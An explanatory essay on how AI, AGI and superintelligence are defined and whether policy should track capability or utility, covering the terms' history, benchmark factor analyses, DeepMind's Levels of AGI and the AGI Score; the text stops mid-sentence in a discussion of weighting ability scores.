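# How to define AI, AGI and superintelligence, and whether policy should follow capability or utility

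## Where the terms came from and what the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people do with their minds, such as playing chess, translating a letter or finding a tumour on a scan. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in all or nearly all domains. Writers disagree about the last two terms, specifically which tasks count, which people set the standard and how good the machine has to be, so AGI already exists by some definitions and is decades away by others.

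OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A few days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports the doubts of Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, who expected Astra to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* includes a reply to Huang from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who complained of "no evidence and no definitions".

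Relatively little of this dispute was about Astra itself. Marcus granted that Astra had made important advances in areas such as programming, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, rated Astra the best model it had ever tested but declined to call it AGI. Some of the scores were also disputed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that two Stanford researchers objected to OpenAI revising published figures after the launch. But agreement on every score would not have settled the dispute. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge a system against. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

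### The history of the terms

The idea of superintelligence is older than the term AGI. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", which would far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that such a machine could design machines better than itself, because designing machines is one of those activities.

The term "artificial intelligence" was by then about ten years old. The computer scientist John McCarthy had put it in the proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, when he and his colleagues wanted machines with the whole of human intelligence. Over the next five decades, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), people applied the term to chess programs, spam filters and the talking guides in shopping centres, until it could mean almost anything. But people also tended to stop calling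 a program intelligent once it did its job reliably. Reading printed text and finding the shortest route across a city counted as AI while they were hard, and as ordinary software afterwards. McCarthy is often credited with the complaint that as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more. These two habits left researchers who still wanted to build machines with the whole of human intelligence without a term for that goal.

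The physicist Mark Gubrud had already defined AGI in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can gather general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gives that wording. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes the same sentence without the words "industrial or military". The omission matters a little, because Gubrud was writing about what factories and armies could do with such machines.

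Hardly anyone noticed his paper. In 2001 a group of researchers around Ben Goertzel was planning a book about the old ambition and needed a title. They turned down "Real AI", and nobody much liked "Synthetic Intelligence", Huxiu recounts. Then Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree, proposed "artificial general intelligence" on the group's mailing list, adding that the abbreviation was easy to say. Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Gubrud himself turned up in an online discussion around 2005 to point out that he had used the term first. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007, and Legg went on to co-found DeepMind; he is one of Burnell's co-authors. (Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* places the coinage in the mid-twentieth century, which fits the ambition but is some forty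 years too early for the phrase.)

The 2007 book used the same term as Gubrud but defined it very differently. In the book, an AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and control over itself, solves many kinds of complex problems, and learns to solve new ones that it didn't know about when it was built. This definition doesn't mention the human brain or work. So from early on, some people used "AGI" to mean a machine that could take a person's place in an operation, while others meant a machine that could learn.

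The range of tasks has also shrunk. Science News describes an early understanding that an AGI could do anything a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind the rest of computing, most of the field narrowed the definition to tasks a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its best-known definition, an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest.

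### Generality and performance

Legg used the word "general" to contrast with narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of job. Even an excellent chess program cannot book a train ticket, so an engineer has to build a different program for that.

The range of tasks a system can attempt is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person but can do nothing outside arithmetic, so it is superhuman and narrow. An early chatbot like ChatGPT was general but weak. It would attempt a sonnet, a tax question or computer code, though a skilled adult would have done most of them better. Researchers at DeepMind built this distinction into a scale of AGI that they presented in 2023. According to METR's summary, the scale runs from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were at the lowest level because they covered a broad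 range of domains but performed below the median skilled person in most of them.

Anyone who defines AGI must therefore choose how broad its abilities must be, how well it must perform, and whom to compare it with. Johnson raised similar questions about OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans": which humans, smarter at what, and using what tools? Someone who compares AI with ordinary adults on office tasks will announce AGI long before someone who compares it with the best specialist in every field, even if both accept the same demonstrations and test results.

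Another complication is that AI systems have uneven abilities, which researchers call jaggedness. Science News reported in 2025 that language models could answer doctoral-level chemistry questions correctly and yet miscount the r's in "strawberry", a mistake we would not expect from a person who could answer those questions. That example is dated now, but in the remark about the eight-year-old, Walsh is in effect predicting that newer models are jagged too.

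Jaggedness, or uneven ability across tasks, makes it hard to give a system a single grade. If scores are averaged, a system can pass despite a serious gap in its abilities. Requiring a pass on every task can disqualify a very powerful system for years over one odd failure of no practical importance.

### Capability, utility and what lies between them

From here on, "capability" means what a system can do on specified tasks under test conditions, and "utility" means what a particular system gets done for its users in a real setting. Similarly, a car's top speed can be measured on a test track, but how much sooner the owner gets to work also depends on traffic and parking. Economists and decision theorists use "utility" differently, for the value a person places on an outcome. Utility as defined here includes harmful uses, so a fraudster who writes more convincing letters with a chatbot's help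 is getting utility from it.

Capability and utility can differ even when the test is fair. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is likely to be much more useful than one that needs six hours, though a test that checks only the answer would score them equally. A high price can also make a capable system less useful. When OpenAI's o3 model did strikingly well on a set of visual puzzles, each puzzle cost about $30 in an efficient mode and could cost about $3,000 in a less efficient one, according to an estimate in Science News. Few people would have a use for an ability that costs $3,000 each time, even though the ability is real.

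Most evidence about capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model is given the same tasks, so their scores can be compared. But the questions may have been in a model's training data, and a good mark in the bar exam does not make a model a good lawyer. David Rein, a researcher at METR, told Science News that even a very high score guarantees little about expert-level work in messy conditions. People who design such tests often agree. Burnell and colleagues, who propose a large battery of them, insist that anyone deploying a system should also try it on the actual work it will do.

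It also matters exactly what was tested. The model is the trained network, comparable to a car's engine. The system is the whole car, which includes the model and its instructions, tools, memory and surrounding software. The harness is the software within the system that connects the model to a task, manages its memory and carries out its actions, much as a gearbox and steering put an engine's power to use.

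Changing the harness can greatly change a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues would test whole systems because developers often do not disclose the parts, the parts may be hard to separate cleanly, and a bare model's score poorly predicts how the deployed system will perform. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

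Even a useful system changes little until people adopt it. A contactless bank card works as soon as it arrives, but it saves nobody any time until shops buy readers and teach their staff to use them. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and institutions, including the changes they make to use it. It can lag well behind capability, but it can also happen before people agree about AGI. Chatbots had already disrupted school and university assessment by 2025, and teachers changed their exams without having to settle what general intelligence is.

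### The two questions

One question is whether "AGI" and "superintelligence" mark useful boundaries. A boundary can be useful because something important changes there, as at the freezing point of water, or it can be a line drawn for convenience, like the voting age. A line drawn for convenience can still be worth having, but crossing it doesn't imply that anything important has changed in the world.

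The other, practical question is what lawmakers, companies and forecasters should tie their rules and predictions to. They could use what a system does in tests, what it achieves in use, or a stand-in such as the amount of computation used to train it. The word AGI itself has mattered a great deal, since an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a trigger tied to it. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman mentioned that this link was gone, as quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

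The two questions can have different answers because a definition may serve one purpose and fail another. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, says people may want a definition to build the technology, to study its effects on society, or to regulate it. Regulation needs a more precise term than engineering does, because courts must be able to apply it. In many jurisdictions, courts give words their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts meant.

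A precise term can fail too. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", starting from a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials used the threshold as a proxy for military advantage, but it became a poorer proxy as computers got faster. They had to revise it six times within a decade, while the controls did less and less to keep computing power from the country's adversaries. A benchmark score or a quantity of training computation can become a poor proxy in the same way.

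Forecasters face a milder version of the problem. If one expects AGI in 2028 and another in 2050, they may disagree about the future, or they may expect much the same events but define AGI with a different breadth and level of ability.

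## What makes a category such as AGI a good or bad one

Forecasters could reduce their disagreement by settling on one definition of AGI, but they might choose a bad one. A category can be useful because it groups things that belong together, as biological species do; because it marks a point where consequences change, as the boiling point of water does; or because it serves a purpose its users share, as the legal age of adulthood does. Each of these reasons suggests a test for AGI.

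Species are the usual example of a natural kind, a category whose members share properties because of underlying causes and not because people chose to group them. If you know an animal is a cat, you can predict that it eats meat and bears live young. But no single visible feature makes an animal a cat, since a cat born without a tail is still a cat. The American philosopher Richard Boyd explained such kinds as property clusters, in which members share many properties, few or none of them strictly required, and some mechanism keeps the properties together. For cats, the mechanism is common descent and interbreeding. The edges of a cluster may be fuzzy, so a hybrid can fall between two species even though both are real. AGI is a natural kind in this sense if mental abilities cluster in machines, so that a system with some of them probably has the rest, and if some mechanism keeps those abilities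 together.

The boiling point of water is useful because something important changes there, even though the exact temperature depends on air pressure. Similarly, AGI is a useful category if a small step across its boundary would change much more than a step of the same size elsewhere.

The age of majority, which England lowered from 21 to 18 in 1970, is a line drawn for convenience. It works because banks and courts need a quick way to tell who can sign a contract, anyone can check a birth certificate, and people accept that a legislature may move the line. Judging AGI as a category in the same way means asking whether the people who use the term want it for the same purpose, and whose ruling on it they would accept.

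### Do AI abilities come as a package?

Psychologists asked this about people first. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little obvious in common. He proposed that a single hidden quantity, which he called g (also known as the general factor), explained the pattern.

To look for such a factor, a researcher calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, then finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between people. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, it accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance, the usual measure of variation. Ten tests that correlate at 0.5 would give 55%. For human test batteries, the share is typically between 40% and 60%.

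Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the method to AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half the scores were missing, so his main analysis used the 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks in a smaller set, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One component accounted for 90% of the variance. That is far above the human figure, although a set of five tests gives a somewhat higher share than a longer set with the same correlations.

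Some of the 90% comes from progress over time. Later models do better than earlier ones across the benchmarks, so any two benchmarks will correlate. Krakauer therefore fitted a trend over time to each benchmark and analysed how far each model scored above or below it. The share fell to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. A model that was better at programming than its release date predicted tended to be better at science too.

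The "fall" in his title is a drop from 92%, among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, to 77% among those released in the following six months. He attributes it to AI companies starting to specialise after they had all been building larger versions of the same design. But each figure is based on seven models. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and benchmarks separate models less well as scores approach the maximum, so the correlations could have fallen without any specialisation. His statistical check retained one factor in both periods and did not confirm a second. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), an analysis of frontier models from August 2026, also retained a single factor, which explained 79.4% of the variance. The benchmarks differ, so the two studies' figures are not strictly comparable, but if the general factor had been breaking up in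 2024, it should have been harder to find two years later.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. He takes this as a sign of trade-offs, for example between knowledge and programming. But the subtraction itself produces much of this pattern, because a model that scores above its overall level on one test must score below it on another. With five tests of roughly equal weight, the remaining correlations must average about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. Competition mathematics grouped with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming. This grouping is better evidence of distinct abilities than the negative correlations are, because the subtraction does not determine which tests group together.

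Other researchers have also mostly found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one that accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. But a 2023 analysis of 29 models found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* treats such conflicts as a sign that the tests chosen did not cover all the relevant abilities.

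If distinct abilities existed, we would expect scores on two mathematics benchmarks to correlate much more strongly with each other than with scores on a programming benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, a fairly small difference. Some variation remains after the general factor is removed, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "Claudiness". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) defines this as strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common at the time among Anthropic's Claude models.

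Benchmark scores rise and fall together across models, but it is much less clear why. Even in people, a general factor in test scores, known as g, does not prove that a single general ability produces them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test might draw on many small mental processes, and that any two tests would correlate just because they shared some of them. A later theory holds that abilities help one another develop, as when a child who reads well learns more arithmetic from books. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point out in *Unsocial Intelligence* that researchers looking for an equivalent of g in AI face the same difficulty, because factor analysis cannot distinguish between causal explanations that predict the same correlations.

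Size is also an obvious shared cause of AI models' scores on different tasks. Wealth similarly tends to give countries better roads, hospitals and universities, which doesn't imply a general talent for infrastructure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found an average correlation of 0.64 between scores on 19 varied tasks. When he removed the part of each score that a model's size predicted, the correlation dropped to 0.48. He concludes that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for size, which seems a little strong, since most of the correlation remained. When he included size in a statistical model, the dominant factor split into two of similar weight, but he got nearly the same split by rescaling the scores and leaving size out, so the rescaling may explain it. Shared causes may still account for more of the correlation than he found,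 because he measured size only by the number of adjustable values in the network, and other advantages, such as more and better training data, can also raise scores across tasks.

On Boyd's account, a shared cause like scale does not disqualify a category, because a property cluster needs a mechanism and large-scale training could be one. "Large model trained on much of the internet" may therefore be a legitimate kind, but this does not set a boundary for AGI within it. Krakauer rescaled his general factor so that the weakest of the 19 models scored 0 and the strongest 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14, GPT-4 scored 58 and the reasoning model o1-preview scored 100. These scores lie on a continuum, with no gap like the one between cats and dogs to show where general intelligence begins.

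A general factor is also compatible with extreme jaggedness. Correlations don't depend on the models' average scores, so if every model scored 40 points lower on pictures than on text, the two sets of scores would still correlate perfectly. Haznitrama and colleagues found similar unevenness with a test in which the player opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. OpenAI's GPT-5, which always had the record, scored 0.63 in one condition where the boxes appeared only as a picture, and 0.99 when text accompanied the picture, although the text added no new information. The models had trouble using information they had been given, whereas the people had trouble remembering it. Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro tended to struggle in the same conditions as people.

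These were models from 2025, and the resemblance in the two strongest may mean that the difference is shrinking. But on this evidence, AI abilities improve together but not in the same proportions as human abilities, so we can't safely predict that a system that matches people on one set of tasks, or even on most benchmarks, will match them on the rest. If AGI were a natural kind, we could make that prediction.

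### Does anything change at the boundary?

A category that is not a natural kind can still mark an important threshold. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2026 essay that AGI no longer marks one. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud", a set of related ideas with no single point at the centre.

Toner doesn't object to AGI being a fuzzy concept, since love and justice are fuzzy too. In the early 2000s every definition of AGI lay far beyond the narrow programs of the day, so a rough idea of the goal was enough. The details would not have mattered much later either if AI had improved evenly, say from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, because it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead it improved unevenly, and the best systems now meet some definitions but fall well short of others. One person may use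 "AGI" for a 2025 chatbot with a few tools, and another for a system that could run civilisation without us. Toner thinks the word had stopped being useful by 2022, when ChatGPT arrived and was general but weak.

She finds that people use it for two purposes. Some want to say that AI is nowhere near its ceiling. Toner suggests that they simply say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", or else "superintelligence", which is just as fuzzy but still distant enough to serve as a direction. (One reader replied under the essay that misleading definitions of superintelligence were already appearing.)

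Others want to predict what Toner calls a phase change, after which the world works differently. This is the boiling-point claim, and she asks anyone who makes it to name the milestone and explain why it would matter. She offers four examples:

- AI that does all of AI research and development, which could set off a rapid cycle of self-improvement.
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses.
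- AI that can supply its own energy, chips and everything else, and could therefore do without people.
- AI that is conscious or has some other claim to moral consideration, which ought to change how we treat it.

These milestones need not arrive together. A conscious system might be bad at research, and a system that is brilliant at research might depend on people to keep its power on. There is also a reason to expect consequences from each milestone, which "AGI" on its own lacks. In AI research, for example, whether automation is complete could matter a lot. Suppose people still do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, while machines do the rest instantly. The whole process can then go at most ten times faster. If people do a hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. If they do nothing, they no longer limit the speed, though chip supply and the time experiments take still would. The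 difference between 90% and 100% automation could therefore be far larger than the difference between 50% and 60%.

That is a steep rise towards the end, not quite a sharp threshold, and whether it would happen is an open empirical question. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any level of capability would transform the economy suddenly, because new technology takes time to spread, but they and their opponents can at least disagree about the same event.

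Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that the growing ambiguity of "AGI" doesn't mean the term never referred to anything. He compares AGI to the destination of a road trip, which can become more ambiguous as the travellers approach it. For most of a drive from Cornwall to London, for instance, "London" is a good answer to where we are going. On the outskirts, the passengers may start to argue about whether they have arrived, because one thinks they did so when they crossed the orbital motorway and another thinks they won't until they reach Trafalgar Square. Their argument isn't evidence that London doesn't exist, and if anything they are having it because they are close.

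Toner could accept nearly all of this. She grants that the word was useful when the technology was distant, and in effect she advises using more specific terms once it is close. The two would disagree about whether AI will meet the various definitions of AGI at about the same time. If it meets nearly all of them within a few years of each other, historians may well speak of the arrival of AGI as they speak of the Industrial Revolution, loosely but sensibly. If it meets some of them decades apart, "AGI" will have been one name for several different developments. The jaggedness of AI's abilities favours the second outcome but does not establish it, because even large differences between abilities could close quickly.

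### Whose purpose does the word serve?

A category defined for convenience works only if people agree on what it is for. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie used the term "essentially contested" for concepts, such as art and democracy, on which people never reach such agreement.

Gallie starts from the fact that calling a country democratic credits it with an achievement. That achievement has several parts, such as free elections, equal participation and the protection of minorities, which people can reasonably rank differently. New circumstances also keep changing what counts as democratic. Each side knows that others use the word differently, and argues for its own use against theirs. Gallie adds that all sides must look back to some shared exemplar, or they might just be talking about different things. Under these conditions, people who know all the facts about a country can go on arguing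 about whether it is a democracy without any of them being confused.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that AGI fits this only partly. Calling a system AGI praises it, the term covers several things at once, its meaning shifts with new cases, and people knowingly use it in competing ways. He leaves open whether these people share an exemplar. The human mind is an obvious candidate, although they disagree about which of its features matter. The partial fit is enough to support his main prediction, that better evidence about what systems can do will not by itself end the argument.

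Aguilera Briones illustrates his theory with the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, definitions based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on DeepMind's levels, psychological testing or the ability to learn did not. Economic definitions could not be applied without data on how far AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, and nobody has yet repeated the exercise independently, so it illustrates his theory but does not test it. His prediction also has limits, since nobody argues about whether a chess program is AGI, and there would be little to argue about if a system met every serious definition.

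He recommends asking who wrote a definition, what they stand to gain from it, who certifies that a system meets it, and who may revise it. We take the answers for granted with the age of majority, because a legislature sets it and no individual teenager can change it. With AGI, the same company may write the definition, build the system and announce that the system meets it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the difficulty of defining AGI to the word "intelligence", which philosophers would call a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone courageous, for example, means saying both that they faced danger and that we should admire them for it. Similarly, calling a behaviour intelligent partly means saying that it is worth having. Choices about what to include in AGI are therefore partly choices about what to value. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically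 valuable work, which leaves out raising a child or caring for a parent at home. DeepMind's levels exclude physical tasks, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that DeepMind gives no reason for this, though making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is no harder to test than much of what the levels include.

They want people to make such choices openly and do not regard them as mistakes, but they think a definition presented as purely technical hides them. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which Blili-Hamelin wrote with more than a dozen co-authors, develops the point and describes one result as an illusion of consensus, in which people hear a shared word and assume a shared goal. Margaret Mitchell, one of the co-authors, gave an example in an interview for *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025). She had worked at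 a company that made assistive technology, where the aim was to help people, and she thinks questions about what helps them get pushed aside when everyone is supposed to be heading for AGI.

But many useful concepts are evaluative and disputed. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) distinguishes a concept, which people can share in outline, from their differing detailed conceptions of it, and gives justice as an example. Health, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list as another thick concept, may be the most encouraging example. Doctors dispute whether some conditions are illnesses or ordinary ageing, and people disagree about how much fitness a healthy person needs. Governments still build hospitals and vaccinate children to improve health, and hardly anyone thinks they should wait for a definition. *Stop treating 'AGI'* concedes that a contested topic is not a problem in itself, and cites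 an argument that disagreement about privacy helps the concept adapt to new technology.

The idea of AGI could guide research loosely, as the idea of health guides medicine, and for many researchers it probably has. But people who use health to guide action rely heavily on narrower measures. A doctor prescribes tablets because of a blood-pressure reading, not because the patient is "unhealthy" in general. Health is also a matter of degree, whereas people mostly talk about AGI as something that arrives. Health ministers never have to announce the day their country became healthy, and a contract that took effect on that day would very likely lead to a legal dispute.

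## Defining AGI by a list of human mental abilities

Researchers have tried to measure general intelligence by listing the main things a human mind can do, testing a machine on each one, and comparing the results with people's. The overall result depends heavily on how the scores are combined. Different ways of combining the same ten scores put OpenAI's GPT-5 anywhere from 0% to 64% of the way to AGI.

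### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the Levels of AGI in 2023. They modelled them on the levels of driving automation, which run from an ordinary car to one that needs no driver. Their scale is a grid of performance and generality. They define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, a definition quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. A chatbot that does thousands of tasks passably but only a few expertly may therefore be general at a low level of performance and narrow at a high one.

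The scale starts at Level 0, which means no AI at all. Level 1, "Emerging", covers systems about as good as an unskilled person or a little better. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the cut-offs for the higher levels:

- Level 2, "Competent": at least as good as the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, "Expert": the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, "Virtuoso": the 99th percentile.
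- Level 5, "Superhuman": better than everyone.

Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso. A general system must reach its level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

The word "skilled" makes the middle of the scale harder to reach than it sounds. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, points out that employers mostly hire specialists, not people picked at random, so the fair comparison is with translators on a translation task and with lawyers on a contract. A "Competent" AGI would therefore have to be as good as the median translator, the median lawyer, the median programmer and so on through most kinds of mental work, which no human has ever been. This helps explain why even the 2025 update of the paper, according to Todd, rated the best systems as only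 "Emerging".

The grid has only two columns, narrow and general, so it has no obvious place for a system that does well on a third of all tasks. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column between them, though someone would still have to decide where each column ends. Aguilera Briones adds that the percentiles must be specified further before anyone can apply them, and that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. Those decisions stay with DeepMind, which also builds the systems. He does credit Morris and her colleagues with being clear about autonomy. They grade how independently a system works on a separate scale, so a system that performs at Expert level still counts as Expert even if it only answers questions.

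### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a different person as the standard. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". The definition explicitly excludes the combined knowledge of all well-educated adults, so an AGI could be a poor lawyer and a poor surgeon, as most well-educated people are. One of the paper's more than thirty authors is Gary Marcus, who complained of "no definitions" when Jensen Huang announced AGI in 2026.

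Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which summarises about a century of factor analysis of human test scores. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory. It arranges abilities in layers, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow ones, such as remembering which items go together, at the bottom. The Hendrycks list contains ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

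| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put some nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
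| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each score is a sum of smaller ones. GPT-5 got 7 for reasoning because it had full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people believe, half marks for finding rules from examples, and nothing for a card-sorting game in which the player must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". All 4 of its points for retrieval were for fluency. It lost the remaining points partly because it made things up. The examiners test for this with questions such as one about Napoleon's strategy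 in South Africa, where he never fought.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. Anyone can mark a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. The score should therefore last longer than an ordinary benchmark, since a company can't simply train its model on the questions. But it is less precise, because two examiners may mark the same system differently, which the paper accepts.

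In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) took GPT-5's score of 57% to mean that AI was already halfway to AGI, and expected ordinary research and engineering to cover most of the rest. They may be right, but the score alone doesn't show it, because some points are probably much harder to gain than others. Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 23 came from mathematics, reasoning, vision and hearing, and none from storing long-term memories. Fast progress in mathematics is weak evidence about how soon AI will be able to store long-term memories. Khoja, who also helped write the definition, nevertheless sees a 50% chance that an AI will score at least 95% by the end of 2028.

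In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so people could not use them to settle the argument about GPT-6 Astra a few weeks later.

### A profile with no total

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind, including Morris, published a cognitive framework that also lists mental abilities but does not combine them into a total score. Eight of its ten "faculties" are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting a first impulse). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

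This list overlaps only partly with the one from CHC theory. Burnell and colleagues treat general knowledge as part of memory, and they measure speed separately from the ten faculties because speed depends partly on hardware and the network connection. If Hendrycks and colleagues had left out speed, GPT-5 would have averaged 60% across the remaining nine abilities.

An evaluation has three stages. Examiners first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, in several formats, some easy for people and some hard. They keep the tasks private so that no model has trained on them, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what share of the sample the system beats on each faculty. A system at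 the 72nd percentile for reasoning would have beaten 72% of the sample. They also estimate the uncertainty, because a system can give very different answers to the same question.

Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of result. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half the sample on each. One at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample, but even then they would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

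"Median" is a lower standard here than on DeepMind's earlier scale. A system at the median for mathematics would match a typical adult with a secondary education, whereas "Levels of AGI" would compare it with people skilled in mathematics. A system could therefore be above the median in every faculty and still fall short of "Competent" on the earlier scale.

Both standards require measuring how people perform, which the AGI Score does not do. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree would not be enough. One of their sample questions asks for the value of k that makes the integral of kxe^(−2x), from zero to infinity, equal to 1, which many successful lawyers would get wrong. If typical well-educated adults scored, for example, 80%, GPT-5's 57% would be closer to their level than it looks. Burnell and colleagues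 criticise earlier frameworks, including this one, for weak comparisons with people.

But their own framework is so far only a plan. The profiles in their paper are of imaginary systems, and they say existing tests have large gaps in their coverage of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. If GPT-5 also scored zero for storing memories under this framework, it would fall below the median on memory however well it did elsewhere.

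### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

A plain average lets a point for mathematics make up for a missing point for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Most people will remember only the total, though, so it is worth looking for a better way to calculate it.

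Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, thinks equal weights punish missing memory too little. A slow system can still learn, he argues, whereas one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. He regards general intelligence as a property cluster and therefore weights each ability by how central it is to the cluster:

weight = λg + (1 − λ)s

Here g is how strongly the ability correlates with the general factor in people, and s is a judgement of how far other abilities depend on it. Each is scaled to add up to 1 across the ten abilities. The number λ, between 0.6 and 0.9, sets how much weight the human data get relative to the judgement.

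Reynolds offers one illustrative set of weights. Reasoning gets 14%, general knowledge and mathematics 13% each, reading and writing 12%, working memory 12%, vision and hearing 8% each, the two kinds of long-term memory 7% each, and speed 6%. These add up to 100%. Applied to GPT-5, in the order of the table, they give:

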